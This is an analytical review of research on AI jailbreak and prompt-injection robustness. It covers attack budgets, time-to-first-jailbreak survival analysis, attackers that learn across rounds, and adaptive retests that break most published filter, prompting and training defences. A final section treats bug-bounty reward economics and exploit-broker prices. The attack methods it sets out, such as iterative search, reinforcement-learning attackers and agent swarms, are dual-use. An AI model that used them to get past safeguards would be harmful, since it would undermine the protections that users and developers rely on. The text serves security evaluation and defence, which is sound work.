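Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders could protect a model by making attacks require more computation, as well as by making them fail. But none of these attacks required much. Ten rounds of the gradient attack on 200 requests took three to ten hours on a single graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. The other two attacks took 9 to 18 seconds per request. These differences are useful for comparing models, but they are too small to stop an attacker.

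### Time to first jailbreak

In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) attacked agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. In their system, one model plans how to get the agent to do a harmful task in steps, and another talks to the agent for up to ten turns, following the plan. If the plan fails, the system tries another, up to ten plans in all. They measured time to first break by the number of plans tried. They tested 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways.

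Some tasks remain unbroken after all ten plans. Nobody knows whether an eleventh would have worked, so these tasks shouldn't be counted as unbreakable or as broken at plan ten. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they handle it with survival analysis. Talokar and colleagues use these methods to estimate a discovery curve, the share of tasks broken by the first plan, by the second, and so on.

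They summarise the curve by adding up its ten values. Suppose an attack breaks half of the tasks within ten plans. If it breaks all of that half with the first plan, the total is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If it breaks them all with the tenth, the total is 0.5. The usual success rate is 50% in both cases, although the attack needed ten times as many plans in the second.

The researchers also scored how much of each harmful task the agent completed, with partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16% when they just asked it to do the task, 28% with up to five plans and 32% with up to ten. Qwen3-Next, an open model, scored 35%, 68% and 73%. Raising the limit from five plans to ten added three to five points for each of the five agents they tested.

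Changing the attack mattered more than doubling its budget. With both limited to five plans, an older system designed for attacking chatbots scored 2% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the new one scored 28%. The new system also used a stronger model to write its plans, which may explain part of the gap.

Survival analysis can also compare conditions by their hazard, the chance that the next plan works if all the earlier ones have failed. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 times the hazard in English. Against Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English. This seems to be mainly because Qwen3-Next used its tools badly in Telugu, so it failed at harmful tasks it was willing to attempt. A tester could easily mistake the lower hazard for a sign of better safeguards.

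### Attackers that learn from each round

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) set three leading models to attack one another in 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model is a coding assistant that must not reveal another user's password. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers all the earlier ones, while the defender starts each round afresh. Each pairing played every scenario five times, for a total of 945 battles. The table shows the share of battles the attacker had won by each round.

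| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

All the rows come from the same battles, so only the number of rounds changes. A tester who stopped after one round would think all three models were almost perfectly robust and couldn't tell them apart. Overall success was still rising at round 15, so the bottom row doesn't show the maximum success rate. But while developing the benchmark, Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios to favour ones where attacks succeed over several rounds, so the gap between one round and fifteen would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of tasks.

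They also tested whether the gains came from learning or just from having more attempts. On three scenarios, attackers with 15 attempts won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none of 36 when they couldn't. The samples are small, but the difference is large enough that Feng and colleagues' formula could badly underestimate an attacker that learns.

The defender's memory also matters. In another test, attackers won 57% of battles against defenders that started each round afresh and 31% against defenders that remembered the earlier rounds. A service that lets users open as many new conversations as they like gives attackers the advantage of facing a defender that doesn't remember their earlier attempts.

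### More capable attackers

A given computing budget produces more successful attacks when the attacking model is more capable. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that none would refuse to attack. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, using four known methods. They measured capability by the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

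The attackers' average success rose almost in a straight line with their exam scores. For most targets, success fell slowly as the target's score approached the attacker's, then quickly once it was higher. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety training.

In Jain and colleagues' battles, success rates varied widely with the choice of attacker, even among leading models. As attackers, Claude Opus 4.6 won 17% of its battles, Gemini 2.5 Pro 12% and GPT-5.4 only 5%. Opus therefore needed about six battles per success and GPT-5.4 about nineteen, so an attacker could pay three times as much per battle to use Opus instead of GPT-5.4 and spend no more per success. These results don't show that GPT-5.4 is less capable in general, because a model may refuse to attack. Jain and colleagues list such refusals as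 a limit on what their benchmark can find.

Weaker attackers can sometimes break strong targets. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used open models with about 30 billion parameters to attack three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. The most effective method, which tries several rewordings at once and pursues the promising ones, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. Making many attempts did not compensate for a weak method, since static attacks succeeded on less than 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts against each of the two models they were tested on.

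Franco found that most successes came within one or two rounds of rewording and that further rounds added little. Jain and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because they had chosen scenarios that take several rounds. The number of rounds a test should allow therefore depends on the task.

His results also seem to show that Fable 5.1 was less robust than the older Fable 5. But he tested Fable 5.1 several months later, with a newer attacking model, and some of the difference may come from that. Any developer who compares this year's model with last year's will face the same problem. Reusing the old attacker makes the comparison fair but understates the current risk. If the developer uses a new attacker, better attacks can be mistaken for a weaker model. Running both attackers on both models would solve this, but it would take twice as many tests.

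Breaking a particular model should therefore take less effort over time, even if nobody changes the model, because better attacker models need fewer attempts and anyone can download the open ones. The first success also takes the most effort, since anyone who copies a working attack can skip the search and send only a few messages. Jain and colleagues' 945 battles took about 104 hours of running time and an estimated 110 million tokens, and produced 108 successes, or about one per hour and one per million tokens. When they replayed successful attacks word for word, 67% of the trials worked against the same model and 12% against a different one.

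### What the computing bill leaves out

Automated judges make mistakes, and a larger budget gives them more chances to do so. Suppose a judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in 1,000 as harmful. After 1,000 attempts on a request that the model never fulfils, the judge has a 63% chance of having recorded at least one success. Hughes and colleagues therefore had people check every recorded success. Talokar and colleagues had people check a sample and found that 99% of the successes in it were real.

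Other judges do far worse. In one of Franco's attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, the judge that guided the attack recorded successes on about half of the requests. A panel of five stronger models confirmed only 15.5% of these, which lowered the success rate to 7.7%. The panel members also disagreed with each other. One rated 20% of all the replies they reviewed as harmful, and another rated 67%.

Even when scoring rules are fixed, the choice of rules can change which model looks more robust. When Jain and colleagues counted forbidden information anywhere in a reply as a success, even inside a refusal, the number of successes rose from 108 to 152. Opus 4.6 lost fewer battles than GPT-5.4 under the original rules (25 versus 30) but more under the broader ones (48 versus 34).

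The models in the risk-compute experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Outsiders can't calculate the same figures for a closed model, because gradient attacks require access to the model's internal workings and the compute formula requires its size. They can count queries and dollars instead, but a company may close an account that sends it 10,000 versions of the same request. For many attackers, getting new accounts would cost more than the computation.

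Computation is also a poor measure of human ingenuity. The figure of 25.7 TFLOPs for breaking Tulu3 with templates doesn't include the work of the people who invented the templates. Panfilov and colleagues note that people have found kinds of attack that automated methods don't naturally come up with, and that these often work on many models. Yet when they predict that human red teams will become steadily less effective against future models, they represent a person by a score of 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. A score on a multiple-choice exam is weak evidence of whether someone will think of a new kind of attack.

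Jain and colleagues also ran a competition that shows how much the human design of an attack can matter. Teams wrote their own attack programs, all of which used the same small open model and had at most ten rounds per battle. The best program's success rate was 23 percentage points higher than the worst's.

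## Published defences retested with adaptive attacks

People who design a defence are usually the first to test it, and they gain little by breaking it. Other researchers have since attacked many published defences with methods tailored to them, and most of the defences did far worse than their designers had reported.

Researchers first retested published defences with adaptive attacks on image classifiers. An attacker alters a picture slightly so that the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, and a defence tries to detect the alteration or stop it from working. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detection methods. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, describes a common source of false confidence in defences. The standard attack calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's error and uses the result to change the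 picture. Some defences made this calculation useless, but pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, and an attacker who understood the defence could find them another way. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues returned to the problem in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Nasr and colleagues write that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke image defences from leading conferences. Classifiers held up better when their developers generated new attacks against them throughout training.

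Researchers had to relearn this lesson for language models, partly because attacks on text are harder to automate. A standard program can find attacks on image models with little compute, and does so better than any person can. A well-known equivalent for text, the gradient attack GCG, makes about 256,000 queries to find one string of 20 tokens. Many researchers therefore tested their defences on lists of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack program on a small budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already found in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) that adapting attacks to each model was crucial.

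### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, released their study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They chose twelve defences of four types:

- Prompting defences add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks off outside material from trusted instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to resist jailbreaks.
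- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) teach the model to resist examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) use a separate model to screen for attacks.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

In every attack, the attacker proposes candidates, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best to write the next batch. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight candidates at a time after reading how the target responded to earlier ones, and another model scores each result from 1 to 10. The search can make up to 800 queries per task. In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacking model also trains on its results, and it receives the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. The researchers checked the successful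 attacks by hand.

Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, they got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The original papers for most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The table gives results for the search attack on 80 AgentDojo tasks. The static attack is a single template that comes with the benchmark. The median number of queries covers only tasks where the search succeeded. The last column shows how many of the benchmark's ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

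| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median queries (Gemini) | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 39% |
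| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard did best on Gemini, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Nasr and colleagues doubt that filters like this would keep their advantage if developers tuned them to raise fewer false alarms.

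GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than Gemini with or without a defence. The researchers expect that a larger budget would break it too, but they didn't test this. They also conclude that prompting defences add no protection beyond the model's own. That seems too strong, because Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance with 80 tasks.

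### Adaptation or a bigger budget

*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes *defence-adaptive* attackers, who know how the defence works, from *iterative-adaptive* attackers, who revise each attempt based on earlier ones. The search attack was iterative, but it also had hundreds more attempts than the static attack and a strong model to write them. The rise in success from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign therefore has several possible causes. Separating them would have required a non-adaptive attack with the same number of attempts.

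The search raised attack success on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to 100%, although there was no defence to adapt to. With Spotlighting, success rose from 28% to 99%, and the median successful search took 14 queries, compared with 13 without it. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from searching at all rather than from adapting to the defence, and Spotlighting barely slowed the search. The researchers measured the effect of inside knowledge only for MELON, where it added 19 percentage points to attack success.

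Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, came closer to isolating the effect of adaptation. They ran three attack programs against eight defences on Google's Gemini 2.0. They tested each defended model with attacks developed on the undefended model and with adaptive attacks developed directly on the defended one. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack program and defence, and worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the attack program poor feedback without making the model more robust, as had happened with images. A tester should therefore run both versions and report the higher success rate.

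Extra queries may add little once an attacker has had a few hundred. *AttriGuard* (2026), which introduces a defence of that name, tested defences on 61 tasks with a modified version of Nasr and colleagues' search. Raising the limit from 200 to 500 queries per task increased the attack's success rate from 82% to 90% against MELON and from 52% to 57% against PIGuard, but did not increase it against AttriGuard.

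Extra queries mattered a lot, however, with a different attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents work together on each attack and share notes, with up to 320 queries between them. The agents tried to make a target model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure when the user had asked it to book a tutor. The table shows how often they succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 100 tasks.

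| Attacking model | Can it read the target's reasoning? | Queries per task | Tasks broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 150 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes | 150 | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No | 150 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No | 320 | 34% |

A tester with only the weaker attacker and 150 queries would have called Gemini 4 Argon unbreakable. Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker could learn from earlier tasks. Gemini 4 Argon broke 65% of tasks against Gemini 3.8 Flash without any stored strategies, and 95% when it could save what had worked and use it on later tasks. These figures are for models without Google's additional safeguards, and a model may be more willing to take a harmless action than a harmful one.

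### A contest that paid for short attacks

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attempted 40 challenges based on AgentDojo tasks. Entrants didn't know which model they faced, or that it might have a defence. But they could see its reasoning and actions after each submission and use failed attempts to improve later ones, much as the search program did.

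Seven ranked prizes ranged from $8,000 down to $250, and first place received more than half of the ranked prize money. Each challenge also had a $200 prize for the shortest successful attack, which anyone could take over by finding a shorter one. A successful attack scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens.

These prizes reward different work. Suppose an entrant scores 4,900 points by breaking a challenge with 100 tokens. Cutting the attack to 40 tokens adds only 60 points, while breaking another challenge adds thousands. If the ranking added up each entrant's best scores, someone aiming for the $8,000 should have tried to break as many challenges as possible. Someone with no hope of a top place had more reason to keep shortening a working attack on one challenge.

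The organisers paid for brevity to encourage innovation. This could have raised or lowered success rates, because each shortened attack that worked counted as a success and each one cut too far to work counted as a failure. The rule also discouraged long, elaborate attacks, although a criminal who hides instructions in a web page has little reason to keep them short. Nobody ran the same contest with a different payment rule, so the size of these effects is unknown.

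The share of submissions that succeeded was often low, but it is a poor guide to how well the defences worked. For each of five defences, the organisers ran one task with and without the defence on six models. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, the success rate was higher with the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, it was 29% without Spotlighting and 44% with it. MELON seemed to help, cutting the rate on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11% to 0.4%. Different people may have attempted each version, or people who had beaten the undefended version may have reused their attacks on the defended one. Either explanation is more plausible than so many defences making their models easier to attack.

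The researchers compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries. But this compares up to 500 people, each making a fresh start, with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A company that hired only one of these three would have missed at least a quarter of the weaknesses that the crowd found. The comparison is also slightly unfair to individuals, who could put less effort into scenarios that interested them less.

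### Eight defences for agents

Earlier in 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had retested eight defences on 100 tasks from InjecAgent, another public benchmark. The defences included detectors, warnings to the model, paraphrasing of outside material, and extra training. The researchers tested all eight on an agent built on the model Vicuna-7B, and six on one built on Llama3-8B.

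The benchmark's own attacks succeeded on 56% of tasks against the undefended Vicuna agent, and on as few as 12% with a defence in place. Against the Llama agent, they succeeded on 9% even without a defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded on more than half the tasks in all 14 combinations of agent and defence. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but 1% of the adaptive attacks against Vicuna and 10% of those against Llama.

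For two defences, the researchers also measured how much of the gain came from adapting to the defence. They compared attack strings that a program had optimised against an undefended agent with strings optimised against the defended one.

| Defence | Agent | Optimised without the defence | Optimised for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for unnatural text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Filter for unnatural text | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
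| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Adaptation added 26 to 52 percentage points here, much more than knowledge of MELON did. These two defences specifically target machine-optimised strings, so it makes sense that an attacker would need to work around them. However, the adaptive attacks used different optimisation methods, which may account for some of the gain.

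The attacks could probably have done better, because stealing data took the agent two steps and the researchers optimised their strings only for the first. However, both models are small, and the attacks required full access to the internals of the model and the defence.

### What static tests miss

The results for GPT-5 Mini illustrate the main problem with static tests. The static attack never succeeded against the model, with any of the seven defences or without one. A reported success rate of 0% for any of these defences would therefore have been true, but it would not have shown that the defence helped.

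Static tests also go out of date as developers train models on known attacks. Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old attack template succeeded 1.5% of the time and a newer one 33%. *AttriGuard* suggests that recent models saw the old template during training. A model trained this way can resist the familiar wording but remain vulnerable to the same attack worded differently.

Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist prompt injection, on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed on the older model. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers developed new attacks directly on Gemini 2.5, the best one succeeded 54% of the time in a test using email and 95% in a test using a calendar. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar. Shi and colleagues write that they would have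 drawn the wrong conclusion without the new attacks.

Static tests are still useful for finding failures. They take few resources, anyone can repeat them, and a system that fails against a well-known attack clearly has a problem. Adaptive tests are much harder to repeat. Kurakin and colleagues note that researchers can rerun almost none of the published adaptive attackers on new models, because the developers have kept the code or the attacking model private for fear of misuse.

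### Were the retests fair?

Some designers limit their claims to static attacks. *RAISED* (2026) does so for its defence and treats adaptive attack as a separate question. Its designers did run an adaptive attack program, but in most configurations it never received useful feedback, so it couldn't improve. They rightly did not count this null result as evidence of robustness, but a claim limited to static attacks does not cover attackers who learn from failed attempts.

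The objection is stronger when an attack requires access that real attackers lack. *SecPO* (2026) reports tests with full access to its model but places them outside its threat model. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that attacks developed on small open models didn't work on GPT-5. A company that keeps its model private can therefore give less weight to results like those of Zhan and colleagues. It can't dismiss Nasr and colleagues' search so easily, because that search relied on the target's responses, though it also received confidence scores from filters.

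The retests also had larger budgets than many of the original tests. But Nasr and colleagues' successful searches were short, with medians of 13 to 46 queries on Gemini and 38 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini. The original designers could probably have run searches of that length. These medians exclude tasks the search never broke, so they understate the effort the hardest tasks would take.

Another complaint is that the retests mostly took defences one at a time, while a real service may use several. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this. Nasr and colleagues say that combinations of filters failed too, but give no figures for them. They did test MetaSecAlign, a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, together with each of the seven outside defences. Compared with the same defence on ordinary Llama, the special training never lowered the search's success rate by more than 11 percentage points, and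 with PIGuard the rate was slightly higher (64% against 61%). But the median number of queries at least doubled with every defence, an increase in attacker effort that success rates alone don't measure.

The most important omission is defences that rely on system design rather than the model's judgement. CaMeL, for example, has the agent plan its actions before it reads outside material, so hidden instructions can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left such defences out because their attacks were bound to fail on most of the chosen tasks. They add that these defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. In *AttriGuard*'s tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, no static attack got past CaMeL, but the agent completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, compared with 58% without a defence. The twelve retests therefore provide little evidence about defences of this kind. Five of the retest study's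 fourteen authors also worked on CaMeL, so a test by outsiders would be especially valuable.

### Newer defences

Early adaptive tests of design-based defences are encouraging but small. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each action an agent proposes against fixed rules. Progent cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack was probably weak, since it succeeded less often than the static ones. The researchers, who work at a security company, used one handwritten template and a small model, and they say that stronger attacks remain untested.

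*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that no adaptive attacker could get its system to authorise a forbidden action. The designers tested four kinds of attacker on 30 scenarios each, with ten attempts per scenario. Even with no successes in 30 scenarios, an attacker's true success rate could be nearly 10%, so the main support for this defence is its mathematical proof.

Simple checks outside the model can also work well. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations of a system that held secrets. The only defence that worked throughout was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This approach suits a password, which a program can recognise exactly, but a check for harmful advice would be much harder to write because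 such advice can take any wording.

Defences that rely on a model to spot attacks still tend to fail. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks on defended web-browsing agents succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

AttriGuard may be an exception. It rewrites outside material to weaken any instructions in it, then checks whether the agent would still take the same action. For their adaptive tests, its designers told the attacker how the defence worked and used a stricter setting than in their main experiments. Attacks succeeded on 7% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10% with Llama 3.3 70B.

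But the same attacker succeeded against MetaSecAlign on only 25% of tasks, compared with 96% in Nasr and colleagues' study. Both teams used AgentDojo and similar search programs. The AttriGuard team allowed 200 queries instead of 800, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because Nasr and colleagues' median successful search against MetaSecAlign took only 37 queries. The teams used different samples of tasks, and the AttriGuard team's attacker may have been weaker. If it was, a stronger attacker could succeed against AttriGuard well over 7% of the time.

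## How rewards affect discovery in software bug bounties

Nasr and colleagues ran their prompt injection contest under a single payment rule, so its results can't show what participants would have found with larger prizes. Software companies have paid outsiders to report security flaws for well over a decade, and some have changed how much they pay. Researchers can use these companies' records to examine whether higher rewards lead people to find more flaws.

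Economists use the price elasticity of supply to measure how the number of flaws reported responds to the reward. It is the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in the reward. If rewards rise by 10% and reports by 2%, the elasticity is 0.2.

### Early estimates

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined the bounties for two web browsers, Chrome and Firefox. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 reports on Chrome, or just under $1,200 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013). Mozilla spent almost as much on Firefox for fewer than half as many reports. Firefox had far more critical flaws, which Finifter and colleagues attribute to its architecture, so these figures don't show that small rewards work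 better.

Most people who earned a reward earned only one. SecurityWeek reported that the study also found bounties to be two to hundreds of times as cost-effective as hiring security experts. That may justify having a bounty, but a company can't tell from it whether to offer a bigger one.

Sridhar and Ng (2021) published the first estimate of the elasticity in *Hacking for good*. They used data from HackerOne on more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other firms and employed one of the two authors. For each programme and month, they related the number of valid reports to the average reward, the programme's age, the firm's size and industry, and several other factors.

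In the main results, the coefficient on the logarithm of the reward is between 0.68 and 0.79, so doubling the reward adds about half a report a month. Dividing the coefficient by the number of monthly reports gives the elasticity. The median programme received four valid reports a month, so its elasticity is between 0.17 and 0.20.

This estimate is probably too low, as Sridhar and Ng acknowledge. They used instrumental variables, a method that isolates changes with an outside cause, only for the arrival of new programmes and the time companies took to fix flaws. For rewards, they used the amounts companies actually paid. Companies pay more for severe flaws, which are harder to find, so a month with a few serious reports combines high rewards with a low number of reports. Sridhar and Ng had no measure of severity, so they could not adjust for this.

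### What doubling the reward buys

Suppose a company receives 100 valid reports a month and pays $500 for each. It doubles the reward to $1,000. With an elasticity of 0.2, it gets about 20 more reports. (If the elasticity stays constant along the way, the figure is 2^0.2 = 1.15, or 15 more.)

The monthly bill rises from $50,000 to $120,000. The 20 extra reports cost $70,000, or $3,500 each, because the company also pays an extra $500 for every report it would have received anyway. If the elasticity stayed constant at 0.2, the company would have to multiply the reward by 2⁵ = 32, to $16,000 per report, to double the number of reports. No data support extrapolating that far, but the high cost of extra reports could lead a company to raise rewards only for the flaws it most wants to hear about.

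### Google's increase in 2024

In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. It left rewards in the lowest tier unchanged. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the six months after the change with the period from January 2023 until the change. Most of them work at Google, and they had access to its internal records of 957 distinct flaws found by 487 people.

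| Type of flaw | Found per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4, 48.3 | $1,507, $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9, 15.3 | $2,292, $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports that reviewers marked as exceptional | 1.5, 4.7 | $5,064, $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The overall elasticity is close to the HackerOne figure. Google's monthly payments on these flaws rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, or about $11,500 per additional flaw, though some of the increase paid for better flaws rather than more of them.

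For Tier 0 flaws, the estimated elasticity was 7.24. Google had been receiving about one every three months, and after rewards rose it received about three more each month. The estimate is very imprecise because these counts are so small, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 32.4. The share of flaws from Tier 2, which covers Google's ordinary products, fell by half. People seem to have moved to harder targets when those started paying better.

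The evidence that the total increased is weaker. The researchers tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and found one for Tier 0 flaws, but couldn't confirm one for all flaws together. Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products that October, with its own publicity. Without the cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and exceptional reports remained.

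Even the Tier 0 result is somewhat uncertain, because the reward table used different categories before the change and part of the jump may come from how reviewers sorted flaws. The elasticities are also based on average payments, which depend on what people find. In two other Google programmes, the average payment rose by 76% even though the posted rewards stayed the same.

After the rewards rose, about as many people joined each month as before, but a small group of the newcomers were unusually productive, and none of them had moved over from Google's other programmes. Existing participants also found more of the high-value flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that some participants are professionals who look for flaws as a major source of income, while others come across a flaw while using a product. The second group needs enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but beyond that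 the size of the reward hardly matters to them. HackerOne's programme managers had a similar impression, telling Sridhar and Ng that beginners cared least about the size of the reward and the best hackers cared most.

### Effort and discovery

A low elasticity could mean that people don't care much about money, which is the explanation Sridhar and Ng favour. Most HackerOne participants worked part time, and 27% were full-time students. Many wanted experience or a reputation, which may lead to a job, and activity rose sharply when a company started publishing the flaws people had found. Curiosity and altruism probably matter too.

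But the elasticity measures the change in the number of flaws reported, not in the hours spent looking for them. If doubling the reward doubles those hours, and most of them lead to flaws that somebody else has already reported, the number of distinct flaws barely changes. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, and others can keep finding it until it is fixed, which took a median of 52 days in the HackerOne data.

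Duplicates are still useful to the company because they help it estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose two testers work independently and each finds 20 flaws. If 16 are the same, each tester probably found about 80% of all the flaws, so there are about 25 in total and only one is undiscovered. If only four are the same, the total is probably about 100, with 64 undiscovered. The method requires the company to keep its duplicate reports, and it underestimates the total when some flaws are easy for everyone to find.

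There may also be few easy flaws left. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied HackerOne's public programmes and found that each researcher's returns fall as she keeps working on the same programme. Newcomers are valuable because they bring different skills and try different things. Falling returns also give experienced researchers a reason to move to a new programme, where nobody has found the easy flaws yet. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, a large difference given that the median is four. At Google, discoveries of Tier 0 flaws tapered off in late 2025, perhaps because people had already found the more accessible ones.

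If new programmes draw people away from older ones, the older ones should receive fewer reports. Maillart and colleagues found that they did. Sridhar and Ng objected that companies may launch programmes just when existing ones are doing well, which would distort the comparison. When they allowed for this, they found no statistically significant effect. However, their estimate is too imprecise to rule out competition. It is consistent with each launch reducing an existing programme's monthly reports by up to 0.22, so ten launches in a month could remove about two of the four reports it receives.

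Competition also makes it harder to generalize from Google's results to other companies. Google raised its rewards while its main rivals, as far as the researchers could tell, did not. Some of its productive newcomers may have stopped working on other companies' products, in which case part of Google's gain came at those companies' expense. If every company tripled its rewards at once, each would probably gain less than Google did.

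### Reporting a flaw or selling it

A person who finds a serious flaw can report it for a bounty or sell it to an exploit broker. Brokers buy working attacks and resell them, often to governments, and some publish their prices. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collects price lists as of early 2026, including one from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. Apple doubled its top bounty to $2 million in October 2025, and TechRadar reported Google's new maximum bounties for Android and Chrome in 2026.

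| Target | Top official reward | Crowdfense's listed price |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone | $1.5 million | $5 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $250,000, plus a bonus of up to $250,128 | $1.5 million |

The broker offers roughly two and a half to six times the basic official reward, though the two columns don't describe exactly the same attacks. TrendAI puts the gap for phones at 20 to 40 times because it compares Crowdfense's prices with prizes of $150,000 to $250,000 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that TrendAI runs. For home routers, the gap is only two to five times.

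Other brokers have advertised more. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero, a Russian firm, offered up to $20 million in 2023 for attacks on phones. These are maximum offers, and nobody outside the trade knows how often brokers pay them. If a finder thinks she has a one-in-three chance of collecting $6 million from a broker, her expected payment is $2 million, the same as Apple's basic award.

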